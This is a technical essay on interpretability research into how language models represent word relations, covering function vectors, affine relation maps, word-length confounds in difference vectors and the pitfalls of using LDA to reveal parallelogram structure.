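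These vectors fit the description of a word offset better than head-based function vectors do. Todd and colleagues note that the vectors work best in late layers and have little or no effect in early ones, the opposite of head-based vectors. But o is the output of a feed-forward block, not a difference between two word representations, so the experiment doesn't establish that injecting Warsaw − Poland would have the same effect.

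### Relations that no fixed offset can represent

As the antonym argument showed, no fixed offset can lead exactly from "hot" to "cold" and back. Nor can a fixed offset work approximately in both directions, landing closer to the right word than to any other, if closeness means Euclidean distance. Let d = cold − hot. For hot + v to be closer to "cold" than to "hot", v·d must be greater than |d|²/2. For cold + v to be closer to "hot" than to "cold", v·d must be less than −|d|²/2. No vector v meets both conditions.

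Todd and colleagues extended the argument to longer cycles. If adding v turns each day of the week into the next, seven additions lead back to the start, so 7v = 0 and v is zero. Yet they extracted head-based vectors for "next item" and "previous item" that clearly raised zero-shot accuracy in GPT-J and three Llama 2 models. With the first vector, GPT-J answered "Sunday" with "Monday" and "z" with "a". With the second, it answered "Saturday" and "y". Without either vector, it repeated the input. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than these examples, because the test set mixes cycles with endless sequences, such as numbers, for which a fixed offset is possible.

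Many-to-one relations cause a different problem. The official language of both Argentina and Mexico is Spanish. If Argentina + r = Spanish and Mexico + r = Spanish, then Argentina and Mexico must have the same vector. Requiring the equations to hold only approximately can help here, provided countries that share a language lie close together compared with the distances between languages. But these countries may differ in many other ways, and each of those differences also appears in the difference vectors.

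GPT-2 Medium doesn't seem to use addition for such relations. Merullo and colleagues tested country to official language, person to nationality, and animal to the kind of animal it is. In these three tasks, the input word did not become a top prediction before the answer appeared. They did see this pattern in two of three one-to-one tasks, but mostly not in the third, noun plurals, which suggests that a one-to-one relation is not sufficient to produce it. This evidence is indirect because it comes from reading the model's intermediate predictions rather than from injecting a vector.

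### Maps that multiply as well as add

Multiplying by a matrix can do what addition cannot. A matrix can flip the sign of a coordinate, which would swap "hot" and "cold" if that coordinate represented temperature. It can also set coordinates to zero, so that Argentina and Mexico end up at the same point. An affine map combines the two operations:

b ≈ Wa + r

where W is a matrix and r is a vector. A fixed offset is the special case in which W leaves every vector unchanged.

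Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, showed how to obtain such a map from a model. Take a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the residual stream at the last token of the name in a middle layer, and let o be the final-layer vector from which the model predicts "trumpet". The computation that leads from s to o is a complicated function F. Near a given subject s₀, however, one can approximate it with a first-order Taylor expansion:

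F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + r, where r = F(s₀) − Ws₀

W is the Jacobian, the table of how much each coordinate of the output changes when each coordinate of the input changes slightly. The researchers average W and r over eight subjects and multiply W by a constant, because they found that W underestimates how much the output changes.

Their main measure is faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model give the same top token. They tested 47 relations, using only subjects for which the model answered correctly, and counted only the first token of the answer. In 48% of the relations, they found a map that worked for most subjects. Adding a vector without multiplying did worse in all four categories of relations. No method exceeded 6% for company to chief executive, a relation without linear structure in GPT-J, although the model correctly named the chief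 executives of 69 companies.

The poor result for addition is not quite a test of difference vectors, because the added vector was the average of o − s, where s comes from a middle layer and o from the final one, usually at a different token. That vector must account for everything that changes between layers and positions, while Vienna − Austria is a difference between two words at the same layer.

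Hernandez and colleagues also tested whether the map could control the model. To change the answer from "trumpet" to "guitar", they took the final-layer vector o′ of a guitarist and added W⁻¹(o′ − o) to the representation of Miles Davis, using an approximate inverse of W. When they chose the layer and the inverse that made these edits most effective, the edits' success correlated strongly with faithfulness across relations (0.84). When they chose the settings for faithfulness instead, the correlation was much weaker. A map can therefore predict the model's answers well at one layer even if edits made with it work better at another.

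Xia and Kalita measured how much each part of the map contributes, using 40 categories of analogies with 50 word pairs each. On 14 kinds of word formation in GPT-J, such as plurals and verb forms, the full map reached 95% faithfulness and multiplication by W alone reached 90%. Addition alone could not reproduce these relations. On other relations, the full map reached 61% and multiplication alone 40%. Addition did better than multiplication on the typical colour of an object in Llama 7B, where the full map scored 70%, addition alone 45%, and multiplication alone 19%. They did not test whether any of these maps control the model's output.

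If a relation between two words at the same layer has the form b = Wa + r, the difference vector is

b − a = (W − I)a + r

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Unless W equals I, this difference changes with the input word. The difference vectors of a relation can therefore spread out in many directions even when the representations contain no confound at all. Poor alignment may mean that something irrelevant, such as word length, has distorted the vectors, or that the relation was never an offset. In the second case, removing directions until the vectors line up could remove part of what the model uses to get from one word to the other.

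### How analogy tests can mislead

The standard analogy test gives three words and asks for the fourth. To complete "dog is to dogs as car is to …", one computes

x = dogs − dog + car

and looks for the word nearest to x. Often that word is "car" itself, because the offset is short compared with the distances between unrelated words. The usual remedy is to exclude the three input words from the possible answers. The linguist Tal Linzen criticised this practice in 2016, because the test may then reward the mere fact that "car" and "cars" are close together.

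For example, suppose "car" is at (10, 0), "cars" at (10, 2) and "road" at (6, 3), and dogs − dog is (0.5, 0.1). This offset is almost at right angles to cars − car, which is (0, 2); their cosine is only 0.2. Adding the offset to "car" gives x = (10.5, 0.1), which is 0.5 from "car", 2.0 from "cars" and 5.4 from "road". With "car" excluded, the nearest word is "cars", so the test counts this as a success. An offset of zero would also succeed. Under the same rule, a zero vector would pass as an antonym vector if "hot" and "cold" were each other's nearest neighbours.

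Tests inside language models are stricter on this point. Merullo and colleagues counted a case as correct only if the answer beat every other token, including the country in the prompt. Excluding the country would have removed their most common error and could only have raised the 21.3%. As a control, Hernandez and colleagues decoded s directly without a relation vector, and this also did poorly. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise defines faithfulness by the single top prediction.

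Researchers testing for this geometry should therefore report accuracy with the input words allowed as answers, alongside the accuracy with no offset. They should give the lengths of the difference vectors as well as their cosines, since high cosines alone support only a trapezoid, whose parallel sides can differ in length. They should also compute the shared direction from some word pairs and test it on others.

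High cosines between difference vectors also need to be compared with a baseline, which should come from mismatched pairs rather than be set at zero. Countries as a group may lie in a different region from capitals, so that even the difference between a mismatched pair, such as Austria and Bern, points from one region to the other. Suppose the centres of the two groups are 3 units apart, and each country shares a further component of length 1 with its own capital. This component is at right angles to the line between the centres and to the components of all other countries. Correct pairs then have identical difference vectors, with a cosine of 1, but two mismatched pairs with no country or capital in common still have a cosine of 9/11, or about 0.82. In this example, an average cosine of 0.8 between correct pairs would be no evidence that the model links each country to its own capital. The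 right baseline is the average cosine after the capitals are shuffled among the countries, and only the excess over it reflects the relation between the paired words.

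## How word length distorts a difference vector

Li and colleagues looked for what was distorting the parallelograms in Gemma 2 2B, and the clearest cause they could identify was word length. They first searched among the directions of sparse autoencoders and found mostly noise. They then computed difference vectors for word pairs from several relations, using the residual stream at layer 0, the model's first layer, where a vector still mostly reflects the token at its own position.

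To see what these vectors had in common, they used principal component analysis. The first principal component of a set of vectors x₁, …, xₙ is the direction along which they vary most. With x̄ as the mean of the set, it is the unit vector w that maximises

(1/n) Σ ((xᵢ − x̄)·w)²

Each principal component after the first maximises the same quantity among the directions orthogonal to all earlier components. A vector's score on a component is the dot product (xᵢ − x̄)·w.

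Li and colleagues plotted each difference vector's score on the first component against the difference in length between the two words' last tokens. The relationship was roughly linear. The direction that tracks length therefore accounted for more of the variation among these vectors than any other direction, including those that separate one relation from another.

### Four kinds of length

Li and colleagues call this quantity word length in their main text, but the plot in their appendix uses the length of the last token. The two are the same if the tokenizer keeps a word whole, but they can differ a lot if it splits the word. In that case, two other quantities could also be called length. The table shows all four for the prompt "The capital of Switzerland is", assuming that every other word is a single token. The split in the last column is hypothetical.

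| Quantity | "Switzerland" as one token | Split into "Switzer" and "land" |
|---|---|---|
| Characters in the word | 11 | 11 |
| Characters in its last token | 11 | 4 |
| Tokens in the word | 1 | 2 |
| Tokens in the prompt | 5 | 6 |

When "Switzerland" is split into tokens, its last token is as long as "Bern", so a drop of seven characters becomes no change. The last token's length is the more natural measure for layer 0, because the embedding lookup works on single tokens, and after one layer, attention has had only one opportunity to bring in information about the earlier parts of a word. Prompt length matters less here, because if both words appear in the same template, the text before them is identical and largely cancels in the difference.

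Language models can represent the lengths of both tokens and whole words. In *Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models on Surface Information of Tokens*, Hiraoka and Okazaki (2024) trained small neural networks to predict the number of characters from a vector, and tested them on held-out words and tokens. With Llama 2 7B's token embeddings, the mean squared error was 0.35, or a typical error of about 0.6 characters. For whole words, they used the model's output at the word's final token. The mean squared error was again 0.35, but the F1 score for predicting the exact length, which combines precision and recall, was 52%, compared with 75% for single tokens.

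The same method had a mean squared error of 9.48 on word2vec's embeddings, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about three characters. Hiraoka and Okazaki note that the comparison is imperfect because the models have different vocabularies and training data. Still, it suggests that length is a bigger problem for difference vectors in language models than in word2vec, which made word arithmetic famous. Because the networks used to predict length were nonlinear, the low error for Llama 2 shows that length information is present, but not that it lies along one direction.

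### An additive model of the distortion

The simplest way to describe the effect of length is to treat a difference vector as a sum:

d = r + kΔu + ε

Here r is the relation's own vector, Δ is the change in length from the first word to the second, u is a unit vector in the length direction, k is how far one extra letter moves the representation, and ε is everything else that differs between the two words. In the simplest case, u is orthogonal to r.

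Suppose that r has length 1, k is 0.3, ε is zero, and every word is a single token. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Gemma. If the first coordinate measures the relation and the second measures length, then

Austria → Vienna, with Δ = −1: d = (1, −0.3)

Switzerland → Bern, with Δ = −7: d = (1, −2.1)

The dot product is 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, and the lengths are about 1.04 and 2.33, so the cosine similarity is about 0.67. Projecting out u reduces both vectors to (1, 0), so their cosine similarity rises to 1.

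The distortion can also make a pair look as if it belongs to the wrong relation. Take the step from an English word to a French one, and give it a vector of length 1 at right angles to both r and u. The French "frigo" is seven letters shorter than the English "refrigerator". With coordinates for capital, French and length, the three difference vectors are

Austria → Vienna: (1, 0, −0.3)

Switzerland → Bern: (1, 0, −2.1)

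refrigerator → frigo: (0, 1, −2.1)

The Switzerland–Bern vector has a higher cosine with the French pair's vector (0.82) than with the Austria–Vienna vector (0.67). It is also closer to the French vector in Euclidean distance (1.41, compared with 1.8). A clustering method could therefore group these pairs by their change in word length, whether or not it normalises the vectors first. Without the length coordinate, the two capital vectors are identical and the French vector is orthogonal to both.

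A stronger length component can raise the cosine as well as lower it. In the earlier toy example, where k = 1, the cosine between the two capital pairs was higher, at 0.8. The cosine reaches its lowest value, 0.66, when k is about 0.38, and then rises towards 1 as k grows, because both capitals are shorter than their countries and both vectors increasingly point towards "shorter". High cosines within a relation can therefore also come from length, if length changes in the same direction for most of its pairs.

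The model also helps us interpret the principal component. Within a single relation, r is the same for every pair, so subtracting the mean removes it. Length could then be the first component even if k were tiny, provided that nothing else varied more. Li and colleagues' finding is stronger because their data covered several relations, so the differences between relations also contributed variance. But a principal component measures how much something varies, not how large it is on average, so we can't tell from their plot whether the length part of a typical difference vector is longer or shorter than r.

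### What averaging removes

A natural response is to average the difference vectors of many pairs. Under the additive model, the average is

d̄ = r + kΔ̄u + ε̄

where Δ̄ is the average change in length. If the changes vary around zero, they cancel. Consider six countries:

| Pair | Change in letters | Difference vector with k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Austria → Vienna | −1 | (1, −0.3) |
| Switzerland → Bern | −7 | (1, −2.1) |
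| Chile → Santiago | +3 | (1, 0.9) |
| Cuba → Havana | +2 | (1, 0.6) |
| Iran → Tehran | +2 | (1, 0.6) |
| Spain → Madrid | +1 | (1, 0.3) |

The changes in length add up to zero, so the average difference vector is exactly (1, 0), which is the relation vector r with no length component. But the individual vectors can differ greatly. The vector from Switzerland to Bern has a cosine of −0.28 with the vector from Chile to Santiago, even though both contain the same r.

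The changes in word length will rarely cancel exactly. If their standard deviation is σ, averaging over n pairs typically leaves a component of about kσ/√n along u. In these six pairs, σ is 3.4 letters. With k = 0.3, this component is typically about 1 for a single pair, which is as long as r, and about 0.1 for an average over 100 pairs.

Averaging doesn't remove the effect of word length when the length changes systematically. The regular plural adds one letter to almost every noun, as in "dog" and "dogs", and sometimes two, as in "box" and "boxes". If every pair gains one letter, every difference vector is (1, 0.3), and so is their average, however many pairs there are. The cosines between these vectors are all 1, so they don't reveal the confound. If the tokenizer splits a rarer plural into its stem and "s", the last token is a single letter, so last-token length drops sharply instead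 of rising by one.

A change in word length that varies from pair to pair distorts parallelograms most visibly, but it mostly cancels when the difference vectors are averaged. A constant change remains in the average, though it leaves the parallelograms intact. A head-based function vector is already an average, so only a constant change in length is likely to affect it. For difference vectors, removing length should affect how well pairs line up more than it affects the average direction of a relation like country to capital.

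### Why a model would represent length

Length is irrelevant to naming a capital, but a model may need it for other tasks. Its input is a sequence of token numbers, which contain no information about spelling, so it has to learn how long each token is from how people use it in text. Length helps it predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width. In emails, source code and scanned articles, a break often comes where the next word would no longer fit, so predicting it requires an estimate of how many characters the line already contains.

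Early evidence came from small models. A linear regression recovers the number of characters in a token from the embeddings of Pythia-70m, an open model with 70 million parameters. The model also gives noticeable probability to a line break near the end of most lines in fixed-width text. In an informal test, removing the length direction from the embeddings or adding it had little or no effect on the predicted line breaks, which did not support the idea that the model uses this direction to predict them. One possible explanation is that Pythia represents token length along several directions, so that removing one leaves enough information in the others. In another model, a similar intervention had a large effect on ending lines after 80 characters.

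*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) describes in much more detail how a larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, breaks lines. Attention heads in the first two layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. Other heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines to estimate how many characters remain. In its late layers, the model combines this estimate with the length of the word it is about to predict, and a line break becomes more likely if the word is too long to fit.

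Interventions also support this mechanism. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the part of the residual stream that holds the line's running character count, the model's predictions got much worse where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere. When they replaced the count with the count from a different position, the model broke the line in a different place. Neither experiment changed the token lengths from which the model builds the count.

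Gemma is also good at predicting line breaks. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested open models on 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. The Gemma 2 models predicted 71% to 78% of the line breaks correctly, compared with 12% to 20% for the GPT-2 family. Model size does not explain the gap, since Pythia-410m reached 64% while the larger GPT-2 XL reached 20%. T-Tech attributes the difference mainly to training data. How much a model uses length may therefore depend on how much fixed-width text it saw in training. These results make it unwise to treat the direction that Li and colleagues found as noise, although they do not establish that Gemma uses it.

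*How Much is Left?* (2026) reports that linear probes on instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters can estimate how many tokens of a response remain. On school maths problems, adding the probe's direction to Llama 3.1 8B's activations made its answers longer, and subtracting it made them shorter. No one has shown that response length and word length share a direction, but the experiment does show that adding a length direction can change a model's output. A length component left in a function vector therefore isn't necessarily harmless.

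Projecting word length out of the residual stream while the model runs may damage abilities that depend on length, such as breaking lines. Projecting it out of stored difference vectors avoids this risk because it changes only the researcher's data.

### Length may not be a single straight direction

Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't fit the additive model's assumption that every extra letter moves the representation by the same amount in the same direction. For each token length from 1 to 14 characters, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all tokens of that length. The averages form a roughly circular pattern in the first two principal components and oscillate in the third. Together, the three components capture 70% of the variance.

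An idealised version shows what this would do to difference vectors. Suppose that the lengths 1 to 14 sit at equal distances around a circle. Going from 4 to 5 letters and going from 11 to 12 letters are then steps on opposite sides of the circle, and they point in exactly opposite directions. Two pairs with the same change in length would have opposite length components. Instead of kΔu, the difference vector contains

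g(length of b) − g(length of a)

where g is the curve that gives the position for each length. Projecting out one direction would remove only part of this term, and one would have to project out the whole plane of the circle to remove it completely.

Li and colleagues' straight-line plot for Gemma doesn't rule out a curved representation of length. A linear probe for the running character count in Claude reaches an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Yet the average activations for the different counts follow a twisting curve, and six dimensions are needed to capture 95% of their variance. A good linear fit shows that length increases steadily along some direction, but the representation may also curve away from that direction. Whether Gemma's representation of token length does this is an open question, and the answer determines how much of the distortion a single projection can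 remove.

### Holding length fixed

One can also control for length by matching it when choosing words, instead of removing it from the vectors. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (Sato and Sasano, 2026) does this with classifiers trained to tell from a token's embedding whether the token contains a given letter. Long tokens are more likely to contain any letter, so a classifier can do better than chance by judging length alone. When Sato and Sasano matched the lengths of tokens with and without the letter, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 84.0% for GPT-J and from 79.4% to 75.5% for GPT-2. Length therefore explained some of the classifiers' success, but not most of it.

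The same approach would work for capitals. Japan and Tokyo, Greece and Athens, Egypt and Cairo, Peru and Lima, and Poland and Warsaw are pairs of equal length. If the tokenizer keeps each word whole, the two words in a pair have the same number of characters and tokens. The length term then vanishes whatever the shape of the curve g, so there is no need to estimate a length direction. If length spoils the parallelograms, these five difference vectors should be much closer to parallel than those of a mixed set. If they aren't, the cause must be something else, such as another distractor or a relation that was never an offset.

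Sato and Sasano's work also casts doubt on the assumption that the length direction is orthogonal to the relation. They point out that short words tend to be frequent function words, while long words are more often rare content words, so length correlates with both frequency and meaning. In another experiment, they trained a small GPT-style model on ordinary web text, then trained it again on the same text with every token consistently replaced by a random string. This kept the grammar and the sentence meanings but broke any link between how a word looks and what it means. Accuracy on the letter test fell from 66.7% to 53.8%, where guessing gives 50%. The experiment tested letters, not length, but it suggests that information about a word's form isn't stored in a separate part of the vector.

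If r lies partly along u, projection removes part of the relation, and you can't detect the loss from the cosines. Suppose that r is (0.87, 0.5) instead of (1, 0). Projecting out u turns every pair's difference vector into (0.87, 0), whatever the pair's change in word length. All the cosines are then 1, even though the projection has removed a quarter of r's squared norm. A relation that inherently changes word length, such as the plural, is likely to have this problem.

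Word length does not distort every measurement. In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each of 800 words influences a model's answers to 150 questions, and how much the word's representation changes across 128 sentence templates. Specific or rare words, such as the names of famous people, tended to have more influence, and the representations of more influential words tended to change less. Tokenizers often split rare words into more tokens, which could have produced both patterns, so Cho and colleagues repeated the experiments using only two-token words. The results were essentially unchanged.

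The control fixes the number of tokens, but the number of characters can still vary from word to word. Cho and colleagues also measured the size of an effect and compared averages over dozens of words per category, whereas the distortion in Gemma affects the direction of individual difference vectors. Their result is a good reason to test for a length confound before correcting for one, but it doesn't show whether Li and colleagues' parallelograms would remain under the same control.

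## Projecting out distractors with linear discriminant analysis

Li and colleagues came across the effect of word length while searching the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders for "crystals", meaning sets of four directions that form a parallelogram or a trapezoid. That search mostly failed. The parallelograms became much clearer when they applied linear discriminant analysis (LDA) to word pairs whose relations they already knew. LDA is a statistical method from the 1930s that finds the directions along which labelled groups differ most. It tends to make any labelled groups look more distinct, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the model.

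### From dictionary directions to word pairs

The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, and each had about 16,000 directions. Li and colleagues computed the differences between all pairs of directions and grouped them with k-means, which starts with k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. If a relation has its own direction, its difference vectors should end up in one cluster.

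The clusters were mostly noise. One possible reason is the number of candidates. With 16,000 directions there are about 128 million pairs, of which at most a few hundred could link a country to its capital. K-means assigns every vector to a cluster, so it could easily mix such a small group with unrelated vectors, even if the group's own vectors were nearly parallel.

To find the cause, Li and colleagues turned to the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, where many SAE directions correspond to single tokens and lie close to the model's activations for those tokens. They then studied the activations directly, using word pairs from Todd and colleagues' dataset. Because these words were already paired, the researchers no longer had to search through many candidates. The pairs were still far from forming parallelograms, so the size of the search can't have been the only reason for the noise.

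Li and colleagues blamed distractor features, but they became less certain of this. In the first version of their paper, from October 2024, they wrote that they had "found the reason". In the version that *Entropy* published in March 2025, they wrote "we believe" instead, and wrote in their conclusion that removing distractors "may" reveal crystals. They also added that they could not always link a distractor to a clear linguistic property. The abstract kept its stronger claim that the quality of parallelograms and function vectors "improves greatly".

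### How LDA chooses directions

LDA starts from vectors with known labels. Here, the vectors are the difference vectors dᵢ, and each label is one of K relations. Let μₖ be the mean of the nₖ vectors that belong to relation k, and μ the mean of all the vectors. Two matrices describe how the vectors vary:

S_W = Σ over k of Σ over i in k of (dᵢ − μₖ)(dᵢ − μₖ)ᵀ

S_B = Σ over k of nₖ(μₖ − μ)(μₖ − μ)ᵀ

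S_W is the within-group scatter, which describes how far the vectors of a relation lie from their own mean. S_B is the between-group scatter, which describes how far the relations' means lie from the overall mean. For any direction w, the number wᵀS_W w gives the within-group scatter along w, and wᵀS_B w gives the between-group scatter. LDA looks for the direction with the highest ratio of the two:

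J(w) = (wᵀS_B w) / (wᵀS_W w)

At the maximum, the derivative of J is zero, which means that

(wᵀS_W w) S_B w = (wᵀS_B w) S_W w

Dividing both sides by wᵀS_W w gives

S_B w = λ S_W w, with λ = J(w)

This equation has several solutions, each giving a direction and a λ equal to the ratio for that direction. LDA keeps the few directions with the largest λ. Li and colleagues describe them as signal-to-noise directions, where variation between relations is the signal and variation within each relation is the noise.

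With K relations, there are at most K − 1 useful directions. The deviations μₖ − μ, weighted by nₖ, add up to zero, so any one of them follows from the others, and together they span at most K − 1 dimensions. A direction orthogonal to all of them has S_B w = 0 and therefore λ = 0. With two relations A and B, only one useful direction is left. S_B w then always points along μ_A − μ_B, so S_W w must do so too, and

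w ∝ S_W⁻¹(μ_A − μ_B)

The inverse of S_W reduces the weight of coordinates that vary a lot within a relation.

This removes far more than projecting out a single direction would. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, according to the blog post *Feature Geometry*, so keeping the ten best LDA directions discards 2,294. LDA also isn't given any information about word length. It removes length only if length varies within the relations, and it removes almost everything else as well. The improvement in Gemma therefore doesn't measure how much harm length was doing. Projecting out only the length direction could measure this, but Li and colleagues don't report that comparison.

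### Two relations and one distractor

A small example with two coordinates, meaning and length, illustrates the method. Relation A is country to capital, and relation B is English to French. A step in A changes the meaning coordinate by about 1, a step in B changes it by about −1, and each extra letter adds 0.3 to the length coordinate, as in the earlier examples.

| Pair | Change in letters | Difference vector | Score on first principal component | Score on LDA direction |
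|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria → Vienna | −1 | (1.1, −0.3) | 0.64 | 1.10 |
| Switzerland → Bern | −7 | (0.9, −2.1) | 1.99 | 0.92 |
| lie → mensonge | +5 | (−1.1, 1.5) | −2.10 | −1.12 |
| bread → pain | −1 | (−0.9, −0.3) | −0.52 | −0.90 |

The means are (1, −1.2) for the capitals and (−1, 0.6) for the translations, so their difference is (2, −1.8). Length therefore separates the two relations almost as well as meaning does if one looks only at the averages. The deviations from the means are (0.1, 0.9) and (−0.1, −0.9) for the capitals, and (−0.1, 0.9) and (0.1, −0.9) for the translations. Squaring and adding them gives

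S_W = diag(0.04, 3.24)

a matrix with these two numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The LDA direction is then

w ∝ (2/0.04, −1.8/3.24) ≈ (50, −0.56)

Length has about one ninetieth of the weight of meaning, because it varies so much within each relation.

Unlike LDA, principal component analysis (PCA) doesn't use the labels, and its first component here, about (0.58, −0.81), gives length more weight than meaning. On this component, the Austrian pair is closer to the translation of "bread" (1.17) than to the Swiss pair (1.35). On the LDA direction, the Austrian and Swiss pairs are 0.18 apart, and each is at least 1.8 from either translation.

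### Measuring and picturing the improvement

Li and colleagues show the effect mainly by plotting the same difference vectors with PCA and with LDA, at layers 0 and 12. In the LDA plots, the clusters are tighter and the four words Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern come much closer to forming a trapezoid. They call the improvement dramatic but don't quantify it, for example by giving the average cosine similarity within a relation before and after LDA.

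The LDA and PCA projections have the same number of dimensions, so dimensionality reduction doesn't explain LDA's advantage. However, neither projection shows how well the vectors cluster in the full space. PCA is a particularly weak baseline here because its first component at layer 0 tracks length.

Two-dimensional plots also make nearly parallel lines more common. In a plane, two random directions lie within 10 degrees of each other about 5.6% of the time. In 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√2304, or about 0.02. An angle of 10 degrees corresponds to a cosine of about 0.98, so two random directions are practically never that close. A projection keeps an exact parallelogram a parallelogram, or flattens it onto a line, but it can also turn four points that were far from a parallelogram into one. Clear shapes after LDA are therefore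 weaker evidence than equally clear shapes in the full space.

Li and colleagues do measure cluster quality after LDA, using the silhouette score. For one vector, let a be its average distance to the other vectors in its own group, and b its average distance to the vectors in the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is close to 1 if the vector is much closer to its own group than to any other, 0 if it is equally close to its own group and the nearest other one, and negative if another group is closer. A clustering's score is the average over all its vectors. In the example above, the Austrian pair has a = 1.81 and b = 2.42 before LDA, so its score is 0.25. The average over all four pairs is 0.35 before LDA and 0.90 after it.

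For Gemma, Li and colleagues plotted the silhouette score at layers 0 and 12, keeping between 2 and 10 LDA dimensions. LDA gives at most one fewer useful direction than there are classes, so 10 would require at least 11 relations. The researchers concluded that relations are easier to separate at layer 12, around the middle of the model, and suggested that the model begins to represent concepts there. The plot's vertical axis ends at about 0.5, so even layer 12 scored well below 1, which would indicate perfect separation.

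The conclusion fits the finding that linear structure tends to be clearest in middle layers, but there's another possible explanation. By layer 12, attention heads have had many more opportunities to bring information about the rest of a word to its last token, so the difference vectors may describe whole words better, especially words that the tokenizer splits. Restricting the comparison to single-token words would help distinguish the two explanations.

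### When LDA and relevance disagree

Li and colleagues want to remove features that are unrelated to meaning, but LDA gives a low weight to features that vary within relations and a high weight to features that separate them, regardless of meaning. For the country-to-capital relation, LDA gives length a low weight, as Li and colleagues would want, because the change in length varies widely from pair to pair.

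They disagree if length changes consistently within each relation. Suppose that, in the example, both capitals were exactly four letters shorter than their countries and both French words two letters longer than the English ones. The average changes in length would be the same as before, but the change would no longer vary within either relation. The ratio J would then be infinite along the length direction, and LDA would keep length and discard meaning. Todd and colleagues' dataset contains relations that come close to this. Capitalising a word doesn't change its length, a regular plural usually adds one letter, and a regular past tense, such as "walked", usually adds two. The change in length alone could separate most word pairs from these three relations, so LDA may retain it.

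LDA can also remove information about meaning. For example, whether a country is in Europe or Asia is part of what its name means, but if this affects the difference vectors, they vary within the country-to-capital relation, and LDA treats that variation as noise. LDA also discards any component that all relations share, because subtracting the overall mean μ removes it from S_B. Removing it may be reasonable for telling relations apart, but the component could still help the model perform each of them.

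This makes it hard to assess the distractors that Li and colleagues could not interpret. We can judge that word length has nothing to do with naming a capital, but the only reason to call a direction without a clear interpretation a distractor is that it varied within the relations in this dataset.

### How LDA can separate noise

LDA chooses its directions using the relation labels, and the silhouette score is computed with the same labels. J compares squared deviations from means, while the silhouette score compares distances between vectors, but both are higher when groups are compact and far apart. If one fits and evaluates LDA on the same pairs, a good silhouette score is therefore partly a result of how the directions were chosen.

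The problem is most serious when there are few vectors and many dimensions. Take the vectors (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). Each is the same distance from the other two, so there's no natural way to divide them into a group of two and a group of one. But the direction (−1, 3, −1) separates the first two from the third perfectly, with dot products of 2, 2 and −2. The direction (3, −1, −1) separates the first and third from the second just as well, with dot products of 2 for the pair and −2 for the second.

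The same thing happens in larger spaces. Finding a direction that gives n vectors chosen scores means solving n equations, with one unknown for each dimension. A solution always exists if the vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least n dimensions. Every vector in a group can then get the same score, even if the groups are random. Software often avoids the resulting division by zero by discarding some directions or adding a small constant to S_W, but the method still tends to fit noise.

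Having more vectors than dimensions reduces the problem without solving it. Suppose that n vectors in p dimensions consist only of normally distributed noise, and we divide them at random into groups of n₁ and n₂. The squared gap between the two group means along the LDA direction, measured in within-group standard deviations, is on average

D² = [(n − 2) / (n − p − 3)] · p(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

When two equal groups have no real difference, 5,000 vectors in 2,304 dimensions still give a D² of about 3.4, so the means appear about 1.85 standard deviations apart. With 50,000 vectors, the apparent gap is still 0.44 standard deviations. On new vectors from the same source, the average gap would be zero.

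Li and colleagues don't state how many word pairs they used. There are only about 200 countries, so the country-to-capital relation can provide at most about 200 pairs. A dozen relations of that size would give roughly as many vectors as Gemma has dimensions. The silhouette scores are below 1, so the groups did not collapse into single points. There may have been enough pairs to prevent extreme overfitting, or the software may have prevented the collapse. Either way, the scores don't measure how much of the separation would carry over to new pairs.

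### Controls for a supervised projection

Another result about the geometry of language models shows how much such checks can matter. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (ICLR 2025) found orderly shapes in the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, an earlier model than the one Li and colleagues studied. For example, the vector for "animal" was perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "animal" and "mammal", and the vectors for different kinds of animals formed the corners of a regular-looking shape. The method first whitens the space, rescaling it so that the vectors vary equally in all directions, and then uses LDA to estimate a vector for each concept.

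In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the original code on five nonsense categories, each of about a hundred unrelated objects. They found much the same right angles and shapes, and found them again after replacing the trained unembedding matrix with random numbers. Even "joy" and "sadness" were at right angles, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. They attribute these results to whitening and to vectors in high-dimensional spaces being nearly orthogonal by default.

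The critique doesn't directly apply to Li and colleagues, because they claim that difference vectors become nearly parallel, whereas vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal by default. But LDA also involves a form of whitening, because solving S_B w = λ S_W w is equivalent to rescaling the space until the within-group scatter is equal in all directions and then applying PCA to the group means. The equivalent of the nonsense categories for word pairs is to shuffle the relation labels among all the pairs, run LDA again, and compute the silhouette score. Only the amount by which the score for the real labels exceeds the score for the shuffled ones is evidence of structure in the model.

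Li and colleagues used this kind of control for another claim in the same article, that SAE directions active on the same documents also lie close together. They shuffled the group labels in one test and replaced the SAE directions with random vectors in another. The real data exceeded these baselines by 954 and 74 standard deviations, respectively. They also trained their classifier on 80% of the data and tested it on the remaining 20%. They report no comparable test for LDA, although running one with their published code would probably take little work.

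The most basic check is to test on unseen pairs, by fitting LDA on, say, 80% of the pairs from each relation and computing the silhouette score and the cosines on the rest. If the directions reflect how Gemma represents the relations, the held-out scores should be almost as good as the originals.

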